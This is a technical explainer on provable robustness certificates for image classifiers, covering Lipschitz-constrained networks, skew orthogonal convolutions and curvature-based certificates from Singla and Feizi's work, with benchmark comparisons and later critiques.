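# Soheil Feizi and Sahil Singla on Lipschitz-constrained networks and curvature certificates

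## Robustness certificates and the Lipschitz constant

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one score per class; the class with the highest score is its answer. Neural networks classify images with high accuracy, but a change too small for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Between 2020 and 2022 Soheil Feizi and Sahil Singla, computer scientists at the University of Maryland, developed two ways to prove that no change below a certain size can cause such an error on a given picture. One limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input, and the other limits how quickly the slope of the output can change.

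Feizi is an associate professor at Maryland and the founder of the company RELAI. Singla was Feizi's doctoral student, defended a PhD in December 2022 and later joined Google DeepMind. Singla and Feizi presented their curvature method at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), and their distance-preserving layer at ICML in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021). With Surbhi Singla, they improved the resulting networks in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021), which appeared at a conference in 2022. Later that year, Singla and Feizi's *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) combined the curvature method and the distance-preserving layer in one network.

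### Adversarial perturbations and the case for proof

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker who has a copy of the network can find one by computing the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change that raises the error fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process. Singla and Feizi note that some perturbed pictures are still misclassified after being printed and photographed with a phone, and that stickers or paint on a stop sign could make an autonomous vehicle classify it as a different sign.

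For some years the usual response was to build a defense, run the known attacks against it and report how many failed. The record of such defenses is poor. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own outputs, was one of the most prominent until Carlini and Wagner found perturbations that defeated it, as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama recount in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). The case study in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) covered nine uncertified defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven of them relied on spoiling the gradient that attacks follow, but the harmful perturbations still existed, and attacks designed to work around the spoiled gradient could find them. Adversarial training, which mixes perturbed pictures into the training data, is more promising, though Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that a network can overfit to the particular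 attacks used in training. The evidence for all these defenses is that the attacks people tried against them failed, and a different attack may succeed.

A robustness certificate is a proved lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. If a picture has a certificate of 0.2, every picture within distance 0.2 of it gets the same answer, whatever method an attacker uses.

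Distance here means l2 distance, the ordinary Euclidean distance over all pixel values, and the l2 radius of a perturbation is its size on that measure. Singla and Feizi mostly report results at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. This small radius allows a change of 36 of the 255 brightness steps in one value, or about two thirds of a step in each of the 3,072 values of a picture from CIFAR-10 (a standard test set of small color photographs in ten classes). l2 distance is also a crude measure of how different two pictures look to people, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can be a large l2 change that people don't notice. Singla and Feizi, working with Cassidy Laidlaw, pointed out in 2021 that networks hardened against changes under one such distance measure remain fragile against other kinds of change.

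Researchers score a whole network by its certified robust accuracy, which the Maryland papers also call provable robust accuracy. This is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at least as large as a stated radius. Certificates alone are not enough, because a network that gives the same answer for every picture has a perfect certificate everywhere but is useless. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy against a perfect attacker, and accuracy under the best known attack is an upper bound.

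### From margin to radius

The simplest route to a certificate goes through the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

In a 1-Lipschitz network (L = 1), the list of output scores never moves farther than the input does, so if the input moves by 0.1, the list moves by at most 0.1.

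A network's logits are the scores it gives each class before converting them into probabilities. The margin of a correct answer is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. The answer cannot change until the margin falls to zero, so a limit on how fast the margin can shrink as the input changes gives a certificate.

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input of a 1-Lipschitz network, and write Δ for the resulting change in the list of logits. The Lipschitz property gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖. The gap between the correct class t and a rival w changes by Δₜ − Δ_w, which is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has +1 in position t, −1 in position w and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

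|Δₜ − Δ_w| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖ ≤ √2 · ‖δ‖.

The gap can therefore shrink by at most √2 times the distance moved, so the answer cannot change while ‖δ‖ is smaller than margin/√2, which is the certificate. The factor reaches √2 when all the movement in the output goes into lowering the correct logit and raising one rival by the same amount. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the certificate becomes margin/(√2 · L), as Tsuzuku and colleagues proved in 2018. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019), by Li, Haque and colleagues, gives the version that Singla and Feizi cite.

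At the usual radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of about √2 × 0.141 ≈ 0.2 to certify a prediction. Suppose such a network scores a picture of a cat 1.9 for "cat" and 1.6 for "dog", the nearest rival. The margin is 0.3, so the certificate is 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.21 and the picture counts toward certified accuracy. If "dog" scored 1.8, the network would still classify the picture correctly, but the certificate would be only 0.07 and the picture would not count. Multiplying all the logits by ten would not enlarge the certificate, because it would also multiply the Lipschitz constant by ten.

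This certificate needs only one forward pass through the network and a subtraction. It uses first-order information, a limit on the network's slope. Singla and Feizi's 2020 method instead uses second-order information, the network's curvatures. These are the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), and they measure how quickly the slope can change. A bound on the curvatures also limits how soon the gap between two logits can reach zero, and so gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, the set of points where the network's answer changes.

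### Why multiplying layer bounds fails

Everything in margin/(√2 · L) is easy to obtain except L. Computing the exact constant of a large network is hard, so the practical course is to bound each layer and combine the bounds. The rule for combining them is that the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in turn is at most the product of their separate constants:

Lip(f ∘ g) ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g).

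The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid upper bound on the network's constant, but it can be much too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only when each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

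Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that, in a network trained in the ordinary way, their layer-by-layer bound was 39.9 times the network's actual Lipschitz constant. Going from the constant over all inputs to the constant near each test picture accounted for a further factor of only 1.13. Nearly all the looseness came from multiplying the layer bounds together, and those bounds were already tighter than earlier ones.

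The problem gets much worse with depth. In 2021 Singla and Feizi worked with a bound of 2.1 on each convolution filter. Over 40 layers, this compounds to 2.1⁴⁰, or about 7.7 × 10¹². To certify a radius of 36/255 with that constant, a network would need a margin of about 1.5 × 10¹². The cat picture's margin of 0.3 would certify a radius far smaller than any change an image file can record.

One response is to lower the bound through training. Tsuzuku and colleagues did this by adding √2 · c · L to every wrong logit during training, where c is the radius they wanted to certify, so that an example counted as correctly classified only if its margin was large enough to certify that radius. Singla and Feizi took up the alternative, which is to build the network so that L cannot exceed 1. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product of their Lipschitz constants is at most 1 at any depth. A linear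 layer is 1-Lipschitz when its weight matrix has no singular value above 1. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions, and dividing the matrix by the largest one meets this condition. The ReLU, the usual nonlinear step between layers, replaces negative values with zero and is already 1-Lipschitz.

### Layers that keep the gradient's length

Networks built this way are hard to train because the Lipschitz constraint lets gradients shrink but not grow as they pass back through the layers. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the error from the output back through one layer at a time, and training adjusts each layer's weights using the gradient that reaches it. Each layer multiplies the gradient by the transpose of its Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. If the layer is 1-Lipschitz, this multiplication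 can preserve or reduce the gradient's length but never increase it. If each of 40 layers kept 90 percent of the length, the gradient reaching the first layer would have about 1.5 percent of its original length.

A network that loses gradient length trains slowly and is also flatter than it has to be. The certificate allows for a slope of 1 everywhere. If the network's real slope is a small fraction of that, its margins are small, and so are its certificates, even where the nearest adversarial perturbation is far away.

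Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) identified the problem in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. They considered networks with a single output, weight matrices of norm at most 1, and activations that act on one value at a time and never decrease, such as the ReLU. They proved that if such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function. It therefore cannot represent the absolute value |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. A ReLU network normally computes |x| by sending x and −x to two units and adding the results. The norm constraint scales each of these two steps down by a factor of √2, so the network outputs |x|/2 instead. When Anil and colleagues trained such networks, they found that the values entering the ReLUs stayed positive most of the time, which preserved the gradient but left the network with little nonlinearity.

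To solve this, they required every layer to be gradient norm preserving (GNP), meaning that backpropagating through the layer doesn't change the gradient's length. A layer with as many outputs as inputs is GNP exactly when its Jacobian is orthogonal, since orthogonal matrices are the square matrices that preserve the length of every vector. A stack of GNP layers is also GNP, and therefore 1-Lipschitz.

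For the linear layers, the requirement means orthogonal weights, with every singular value equal to 1. Dividing the weights by their largest singular value is not enough, because the smaller ones can stay below 1 and still shrink the gradient. Anil and colleagues also proved that if a norm-constrained network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, orthonormal matrices can replace all its weights without changing the function it computes.

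They also had to replace the ReLU, which discards the gradient wherever its input is negative. They used GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, and it puts the larger value of each pair first, so (−1, 3, 2, 0.5) becomes (3, −1, 2, 0.5). Sorting preserves the gradient's norm because its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal. It is still nonlinear, because the permutation depends on the input. The network can now represent the absolute value exactly. It maps x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), applies MaxMin to get (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), then subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2 to get |x|.

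Anil and colleagues then proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, although the proof does not guarantee that training will find a good approximation. A recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), still credits them with showing that a norm-constrained network must preserve gradient length at each layer to stay expressive.

Their experiments, however, used fully connected layers, in which every input value feeds every output value. Image classifiers rely on convolutions, which slide one small filter across the whole picture. A convolution is a linear map, so the GNP condition again requires an orthogonal matrix. But this matrix is enormous and must keep the repeating pattern that the sliding filter gives it, which standard methods of orthogonalizing a matrix do not preserve. In 2019, Li and colleagues built an orthogonal convolution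 that trained slowly and, in Singla and Feizi's later tests, lost accuracy as networks grew deeper. The 2021 layer instead achieves orthogonality by using the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix.

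## Skew orthogonal convolutions and the networks built from them

Exponentiating any real number a gives a positive number, so a training procedure that needs a positive weight can adjust a freely and use eᵃ. Skew-symmetric matrices lead to orthogonal ones in the same way. A matrix A is skew-symmetric if it equals minus its own transpose, and its exponential is the sum

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + ⋯

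If A is skew-symmetric, transposing every term in the series for exp(A) gives exp(−A), which is the inverse of exp(A). Since its transpose is its inverse, exp(A) is orthogonal. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), exp(A) rotates the plane by one radian, about 57 degrees.

Singla and Feizi built their skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) on this property. The layer takes an unconstrained filter, modifies it so that the convolution has a skew-symmetric Jacobian, and applies the exponential of that Jacobian to the input.

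### From a free filter to an orthogonal layer

The Jacobian has to keep the repeating pattern of a convolution, so its skew-symmetry must come from the filter. Flipping a filter of odd width transposes its Jacobian, so subtracting the flipped copy from the original produces a skew-symmetric one. Take a one-dimensional filter with weights [a, b, c]. Its flipped copy is [c, b, a], and the difference is [a − c, 0, c − a]. With d = a − c, the new filter replaces each pixel with d times its left neighbor minus d times its right neighbor. On a row of four pixels, that is the matrix

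```
0  −d   0   0
d   0  −d   0
0   d   0  −d
0   0   d   0
```

Real layers have many channels, which are parallel grids of values, with separate weights from each input channel to each output channel. In these layers, the flipped copy of the filter must also have its input and output channels swapped. Singla and Feizi proved that an odd-sized filter has a skew-symmetric Jacobian if and only if it equals some filter M minus the flipped, channel-swapped copy of M.

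The next step is to scale the filter down, because the exponential series needs more terms when the Jacobian's norm (its largest singular value) is large. Computing that norm exactly is slow. For a 7×7 filter on a 224×224 color picture, the Jacobian can have 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns. SOC uses a cheaper upper bound that Singla and Feizi proved in *Fantastic Four* (2019). It rearranges the weights of an h × w filter into four different matrices R, S, T and U, and

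‖J‖ ≤ √(hw) · min(‖R‖, ‖S‖, ‖T‖, ‖U‖).

The factor √(hw) is easiest to see for T, which turns each h × w patch of the picture into one output pixel. Each input pixel falls in at most hw patches, so the patches together have at most √(hw) times the length of the picture, and T stretches each patch by at most ‖T‖. Singla and Feizi checked the bound on 17 filters from a trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The bound was 1.8 times the exact norm for the first filter and 1.02 to 1.55 times for the rest. Computing it took about 0.03 seconds for most filters, while one exact method took 0.9 to 16 seconds.

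SOC divides the filter by the smallest of the four norms. For a 3×3 filter, this leaves a Jacobian norm of at most 3. The layer then multiplies the filter by 0.7, which lowers the proved bound to 2.1. Singla and Feizi found that this scaling made training converge faster without reducing accuracy.

The layer never forms exp(J) as a matrix. It convolves the picture X with the scaled filter L, convolves the result again, and adds up the outputs with the weights of the series:

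X + L⋆X + L⋆(L⋆X)/2! + L⋆(L⋆(L⋆X))/3! + ⋯

Hoogeboom and colleagues introduced this operation, the convolution exponential, in 2020. Singla and Feizi added the skew-symmetric filter, which makes the result orthogonal, and a bound on the error from truncating the exponential's infinite series.

To output fewer channels than it receives, the layer computes as many output channels as there are input channels and keeps only the first ones required. To output more, it adds channels of zeros to the input. To halve the height and width, it first rearranges each 2×2 block of pixels into four channels, which doesn't change the norm of the input.

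### How many terms are enough

Stopping the exponential series after k terms leaves an error of at most ‖J‖ᵏ/k! in norm. The proof uses the fact that a skew-symmetric matrix has purely imaginary eigenvalues. For an imaginary number iθ, the remainder after k terms is at most |θ|ᵏ/k!, and the same bound holds for the matrix, with ‖J‖ in place of |θ|. The usual bound for general matrices has an extra factor of e^‖J‖.

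The 2×2 rotation example has norm 1, so the error after six terms is at most 1/720, or about 0.00139. The six terms sum to a matrix with 0.54167 on the diagonal and ±0.84167 off it, while the exact values are cos 1 ≈ 0.54030 and ±sin 1 ≈ ±0.84147. The actual error is about 0.00138, just under the bound.

Singla and Feizi use six terms in training, for speed, and twelve in evaluation. The largest norm they measured in any trained layer was just under 1.8, and at 1.8 twelve terms leave an error of at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. Their iterative method approaches the true norm from below, so the true value could be higher. At the proved limit of 2.1, the error bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Even then, 40 layers together could stretch a distance by a factor of only 1.0006, which would shrink a certificate by less than 0.1%. Six terms would not be enough for certification, because at a norm of 1.8 their error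 bound is 0.047 per layer, which could compound to a factor of more than six over 40 layers.

SOC cannot represent every orthogonal convolution. The exponential of a real skew-symmetric matrix always has determinant +1, so the layer can rotate its input but not reflect it. A norm limit of 2.1 also restricts the rotation angles to about 120 degrees. In principle a limit of π would be enough, since adding a full turn to an angle changes nothing. Singla and Feizi proved that every skew-symmetric matrix has the same exponential as one with norm at most π. But that second matrix may not be the Jacobian of any convolution, and they left open how to parametrize the complete set of orthogonal convolutions.

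### Results against BCOP

The main alternative to skew orthogonal convolutions was BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parametrization), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2019. It builds a k × k filter from 1×2 and 2×1 orthogonal filters, which requires keeping 2k − 1 matrices orthogonal throughout training. It can represent only some orthogonal convolutions, and it has no proven bound on its numerical error.

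To compare the two, Singla and Feizi designed LipConvnet-n, a 1-Lipschitz classifier with n convolution layers. The layers form five stages, each ending in a convolution that halves the height and width. A MaxMin activation follows every convolution, and a final linear layer produces the logits. They trained each network for 200 epochs (passes over the training data) on one GPU. The table gives standard accuracy, certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255, and seconds per epoch.

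| Data and depth | BCOP standard | BCOP certified | BCOP time | SOC standard | SOC certified | SOC time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 74.35% | 58.01% | 96 s | 75.78% | 59.16% | 31 s |
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 69.84% | 52.10% | 170 s | 76.43% | 61.92% | 77 s |
| CIFAR-10, 40 layers | 60.17% | 38.87% | 295 s | 71.63% | 54.36% | 145 s |
| CIFAR-100, 5 layers | 42.61% | 28.67% | 94 s | 42.73% | 27.82% | 31 s |
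| CIFAR-100, 20 layers | 36.13% | 22.50% | 172 s | 43.07% | 29.18% | 76 s |
| CIFAR-100, 40 layers | 19.97% | 8.66% | 289 s | 41.83% | 27.98% | 140 s |

SOC trains in a third to a half of the time BCOP takes and is far more accurate in deep networks. (The paper's introduction gives gains of 2.82 and 3.91 points for the 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, but those are the 15-layer gains. The 20-layer gains are 6.59 and 9.82 points.) But the 40-layer gap overstates SOC's practical advantage, because anyone using BCOP would choose a shallower network. BCOP's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.48 percent, at 10 layers, and SOC's was 61.92 percent, at 20. On CIFAR-100, the best figures were 28.67 percent for BCOP and 29.39 percent for SOC. SOC doesn't keep improving with depth either, and on CIFAR-10 it loses more than seven points of certified accuracy between 20 and 40 layers.

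Orthogonal convolutions alone reduce accuracy only slightly. When Singla and Feizi put SOC layers into a ResNet-18 and trained it normally on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.10 to 94.24 percent, although each epoch took eight times as long. That network has no useful certificate because each block adds its input to its output, which can double the Lipschitz constant. The much lower accuracy of the LipConvnets, around 76 percent, therefore seems to come mostly from constraining the whole network.

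Trockman and Kolter introduced another orthogonal convolution, the Cayley layer, in 2021. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) explains that this layer also starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A but computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ instead of the exponential. It works on the image's Fourier transform, where a convolution that wraps around at the edges splits into one small matrix per frequency. Singla and colleagues tested SOC, BCOP and Cayley layers in the same LipConvnets and chose SOC as their baseline because it performed best.

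### Changes to the rest of the network

Singla and colleagues kept the SOC layer and improved other parts of the network, starting with the last layer. The final weight matrix W has one row per class, and earlier 1-Lipschitz networks required these rows to be orthogonal and have length 1. Because the lengths were fixed, training could raise a class's score only by rotating its row, and all the other rows then had to rotate too to stay orthogonal. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, learning about one class kept disturbing what the network had learned about the other 99.

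Their remedy, last layer normalization, keeps the unit length but drops the orthogonality. The logits as a whole may then no longer be 1-Lipschitz, but the output g(x) of the layers below still is. The gap between the logits of classes l and i is (W_l − W_i) · g(x) plus a constant, so moving the input by a distance r changes it by at most r · ‖W_l − W_i‖. The certificate for an answer l is the smallest value, over all rival classes i, of

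(logit of l − logit of i) / ‖W_l − W_i‖.

The denominator is √2 for orthogonal rows, which gives the usual margin/√2, and smaller for rows that point in similar directions. If the rows for "cat" and "dog" are 60 degrees apart, the denominator is 1, and a gap of 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.3 instead of 0.21. But a gap of 0.3 is also harder to produce when the rows are closer together, so only experiments could show whether the change helps.

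The second change concerns the training objective. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, has almost no gradient once the network classifies an example confidently, so training stops enlarging the margin even where the network has room to do so. Singla and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the certificate from the loss, which rewards larger margins. Their first version also counted the negative margins of misclassified examples, and it put so much weight on these that the certificates of correctly classified pictures stayed small. The final certificate regularizer therefore counts only correctly classified examples:

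loss = cross-entropy − γ · max(0, margin/√2).

They also generalized the MaxMin activation to the Householder activation, which has a learnable unit vector v. It leaves its input z unchanged if v · z is positive and otherwise reflects z across the plane perpendicular to v. Both cases preserve length, and they give the same output on the plane, so the function is continuous. Singla and colleagues proved that if a continuous, piecewise linear, gradient norm preserving function switches from one linear rule to another across a plane, the two rules must differ by a reflection across that plane. MaxMin is the special case in which the plane is the diagonal z₁ = z₂, so reflecting swaps the two values. In practice the network applies the activation to pairs of channels, starts each pair as MaxMin, and learns one angle per pair.

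For LipConvnet-15 the results were as follows, with each row adding one change to the row above it.

| LipConvnet-15 | Standard | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: SOC with MaxMin | 42.92% | 28.81% | 10.73% |
| + last layer normalization | 47.72% | 33.52% | 13.76% |
| + Householder activation | 47.72% | 33.97% | 13.81% |
| + certificate regularizer | 47.61% | 34.54% | 15.09% |
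| CIFAR-10: SOC with MaxMin | 76.68% | 61.36% | 29.66% |
| + Householder activation | 77.41% | 61.92% | 31.10% |
| + certificate regularizer | 76.39% | 62.96% | 35.47% |

Last layer normalization accounts for most of the gain on CIFAR-100. It made no significant difference with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which fits the explanation about crowded rows. It also works outside SOC. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found that it greatly improved every method they compared on CIFAR-100, including their own. The regularizer helps most at the larger radius, where it added more than four points on CIFAR-10 and lowered standard accuracy by one point. Householder activations helped little at 15 layers but more in deep networks, adding 4.35 points at the larger radius in the 40-layer network on CIFAR-10.

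Later in 2022 Singla and Feizi reduced SOC's training time. The layer applies the same filter several times in succession, so the exact gradient for its weights is a sum with one term per convolution, and each term requires a pass over every patch of the image. They replaced the sum with a single term, computed from two intermediate results that the forward and backward passes already produce. The series divides the dropped terms by factorials, so they are small. The time per epoch fell from 67 to 49 seconds in a network with 16 SOC layers, and from 156 to 106 seconds in one with 41. The approximation affects only training, so the certificates remain valid. Singla and Feizi report almost no loss of accuracy, but the networks they timed also had new pooling layers and a small nonlinear network in place of the last layer, so the accuracy figures do not isolate the effect of the approximation.

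### Running costs and later implementations

SOC is slow to run after training because, with twelve terms, it performs eleven convolutions per layer on every image. BCOP constructs its filter once and then applies it like any other filter. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, timed both methods in a ResNet-34 on 224×224 images. With SOC, classification took 8.6 times as long as with plain convolutions and training took 4.9 times as long, compared with 1.25 and 2.9 times for BCOP. SOC had trained faster than BCOP on the 32×32 CIFAR images, but it trained more slowly on these larger ones. BCOP's extra work goes into constructing the filter and does not depend on image size, while the work in SOC's repeated convolutions grows with it.

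Prach and colleagues compared seven kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer under equal training time (2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU), so slower layers got fewer passes over the data. They also found that SOC needs more computation at inference than the others. In training, it needs about five times as much memory as a plain convolution to store intermediate results when processing an image, the most of the seven. SOC compares better in wide networks because its computation grows with the square of the number of channels, as a plain convolution's does, while five of the other six layers include steps whose computation grows with the cube.

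Available computing power may also explain part of SOC's lead over BCOP. Boissin and colleagues wrote a faster implementation of BCOP and scaled the network from 2.6 million to 41.3 million parameters. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 58.2 to 64.3 percent, above the 62.7 percent they list for a 20-layer SOC network with 27 million parameters. They did not use last layer normalization or the certificate regularizer.

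Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe SOC as a partial exception among layers of its type, because a network cannot compute its filter once and store it. This is true of the original implementation, but Boissin and colleagues combine the repeated convolutions into one larger filter, which the network computes once and applies in a single step. They report that the gain in speed is "limited in practice", since convolution software works best with small filters. The memory savings are more useful, because training no longer has to store an intermediate result for every term. Their library, which they present in *Orthogonium* (2025), includes this version and replaces the Fantastic Four scaling with another that needs three or four iterations instead of six.

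While testing the library, Boissin and colleagues raised two doubts about the original code. The first is that SOC's proofs assume filters that wrap around at the image's edges, while the code pads the edges with zeros. This difference is harmless. The flipped-filter construction also gives a skew-symmetric Jacobian with zero padding, as the four-pixel matrix shows. The Fantastic Four bound still holds too, because zero padding is equivalent to adding a blank border, applying the wrap-around filter and cropping the result, and the bound does not depend on image size.

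The other, more serious doubt is about the Householder activation. Boissin and colleagues report that the original version lacked a factor of 1/√2 and could stretch distances by √2. The published formula is orthogonal for every angle, so any such fault must be in the code. If the networks in the 2022 results ran on faulty code, the certificates used for the Householder rows would be too large. The gains from last layer normalization alone would be unaffected, since those networks used MaxMin.

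## Certificates and training based on bounded curvature

The certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network with a margin of 0.3 is the same whether the margin shrinks at the fastest permitted rate near the image or hardly changes. Singla and Feizi's 2020 curvature method also uses the network's outputs and slopes around the image. It works on ordinary layers but requires smooth activations, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero.

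### The nearest point on the decision boundary

Let x₀ be a correctly classified image and f(x) the logit of the correct class minus the logit of one rival class. Then f is positive at x₀ and zero on the decision boundary, where the two classes tie. The exact certificate against this rival is the distance r from x₀ to the nearest boundary point. Computing r is hard because the boundary can have a complicated shape, and finding one boundary point does not rule out a closer one.

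The usual approach in optimization is to replace the condition f(x) = 0 with a cost. For any number η, define the dual function

d(η) = minimum over x of [ ½‖x − x₀‖² + η·f(x) ].

At the nearest boundary point, the second term is zero, so the bracket equals ½r². The minimum over all x cannot be larger, so d(η) ≤ ½r², and √(2·d(η)) is a valid certificate for every η with d(η) ≥ 0. The best certificate comes from the η that maximizes d(η).

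But d(η) is itself a minimum, and f is a neural network, so gradient descent could stop at a local minimum. A bound on the curvature prevents this. Suppose the eigenvalues of f's Hessian lie between m and M at every input, with m negative and M positive. The Hessian of ½‖x − x₀‖² is the identity matrix, so the Hessian of the bracket is I + η∇²f. For positive η, its eigenvalues are at least 1 + ηm, which is nonnegative when η ≤ −1/m. The same argument for negative η gives η ≥ −1/M. Between these limits the bracket is convex, so gradient descent finds its global minimum.

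Singla and Feizi define the curvature-based robustness certificate (CRC) as the distance from x₀ to the minimizing x at the best η. If this x lies on the boundary, the certificate is exact. The bracket then equals ½‖x − x₀‖², which cannot exceed ½r², and no boundary point is closer than r, so x must be a nearest boundary point. If η reaches its limit of −1/m while f(x) is still positive, the CRC is a lower bound on r, because it is smaller than √(2·d(η)), which cannot exceed r.

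One example is f(x) = 1 − x/2 − x²/2, where x is a single number and x₀ = 0. The second derivative is −1 everywhere, so η can go up to 1. The bracketed expression is ½(1 − η)x² − ηx/2 + η, which has its minimum at x = η/(2(1 − η)). With η = 2/3, the minimum is at x = 1, where f is zero. The dual value is ½ and the certificate is 1. This is exact because the only other boundary point, x = −2, is farther from x₀.

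If the best available curvature bound were 4 instead of 1, η could not exceed 1/4 and the minimizer would be x = 1/6. The CRC would fall from 1 to 0.17, although √(2·d(η)) would still give a certified radius of 0.69. The function is the same, so the drop comes entirely from the loose bound.

### Bounding the curvature from the weights

To bound the curvature of a network, Singla and Feizi derived a formula for its Hessian. For output i of a fully connected network with L layers, it is

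∇²zᵢ = Σ Bᵀ · diag(F ⊙ σ″(z)) · B,

with one term for each layer I from 1 to L − 1. B is the Jacobian of the values entering that layer's activations with respect to the input pixels. F holds the derivatives of output i with respect to the layer's activations, and σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A layer thus adds a lot of curvature when the pixels strongly affect its units, the activations bend sharply and the output depends heavily on them.

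In a network with two layers (one hidden layer), only σ″ in this formula depends on the input image. For the softplus activation, log(1 + eˣ), σ″ lies between 0 and 0.25. Using the extreme values of σ″ in each entry gives two fixed matrices that bound the Hessian from above and below. Their extreme eigenvalues serve as M and m.

Deeper networks need a cruder bound K, with M = K and m = −K:

K = h · Σ (r_I)² · max(S_I).

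Here h is the largest possible size of σ″. The number r_I is the product of the norms of the weight matrices up to layer I, multiplied by a bound on the slope of each activation passed. S_I is a similar product of the absolute values of the later weights. This bound therefore also has the problem of multiplying layer bounds, and here the product is squared.

Singla and Feizi measured how loose K is by comparing it with the largest curvature they found at any test image, averaged over pairs of classes. In sigmoid networks trained without any control on curvature, K was 72 against a measured 7.2 with two layers, 3,295 against 19 with three, and 343,582 against 87 with four. The measured values are underestimates, since the curvature could be higher away from the test images, but this is unlikely to explain the nearly 4,000-fold gap with four layers.

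### Computing the certificate and training for it

The certificate algorithm searches for η by bisection. It starts halfway between −1/M and −1/m and minimizes the bracket. If f is still positive at the minimizer, the point has not reached the boundary and η must rise; otherwise η must fall. Each step halves the remaining interval, and the algorithm takes at most 30 of them. For positive η, the inner minimization repeats this update up to 20 times:

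x ← (x₀ + ηK·x − η∇f(x)) / (1 + ηK).

One certificate can therefore take 600 gradient computations, while certifying a 1-Lipschitz network takes a single forward pass. On a CPU, Singla and Feizi's implementation took about 0.2 seconds per image for a two-layer network and 0.8 seconds for a four-layer one.

The same idea gives an attack, which looks for the point within distance ρ of x₀ where f is smallest. The corresponding dual function is the minimum over x of f(x) + (η/2)(‖x − x₀‖² − ρ²), and the expression being minimized is convex in x whenever η ≥ −m. If the solution lies at distance exactly ρ from x₀, it is provably the worst perturbation of that size, a guarantee that ordinary attacks don't provide.

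Curvature-based robust training (CRT) trains the network on these attack points and adds a penalty on the curvature bound:

loss = cross-entropy at the attack point + γ·K.

The penalty can be part of ordinary training because K depends only on the weights and has a computable gradient. A larger γ produces a flatter network with a tighter bound, but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Results on MNIST

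Singla and Feizi mainly tested the method on MNIST, which contains small grayscale images of handwritten digits, using fully connected networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer. They compared CRT with CROWN-IBP and COAP, two earlier training methods that bound a network's outputs over a given region of inputs. The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.58. CRT uses softplus activations. The other two methods use ReLUs, which gave CROWN-IBP better certified accuracy than softplus did.

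| Layers | CRT | CROWN-IBP | COAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% / 69.79% | 89.49% / 44.96% | 89.33% / 44.29% |
| 3 | 97.43% / 57.78% | 87.77% / 44.74% | 89.12% / 44.21% |
| 4 | 95.60% / 53.19% | 84.4% / 43.83% | 90.17% / 44.66% |

CRT is well ahead on both measures, but its lead in certified accuracy shrinks from 25 points to less than 9 as depth increases. The lead is also smaller at the easier radius of 0.5, where CRT certifies 95.5 percent with a two-layer network, against 91.38 percent for CROWN-IBP. It is smaller again on the harder Fashion-MNIST dataset, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits. There, at radius 1.58, CRT certifies 54.39, 53.4 and 49.6 percent, and the better of the two other methods reaches between 48 and 49 percent at each depth.

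With sigmoid activations and a strong penalty, the certificate was exact for 44.17 percent of MNIST test images with two layers, 22.59 percent with three and 19.53 percent with four. The attack found the provably worst perturbation of size 0.5 for every image in all three networks. Without the penalty, the certificate was exact for 2.24 percent of images with two layers and for almost none in the deeper networks.

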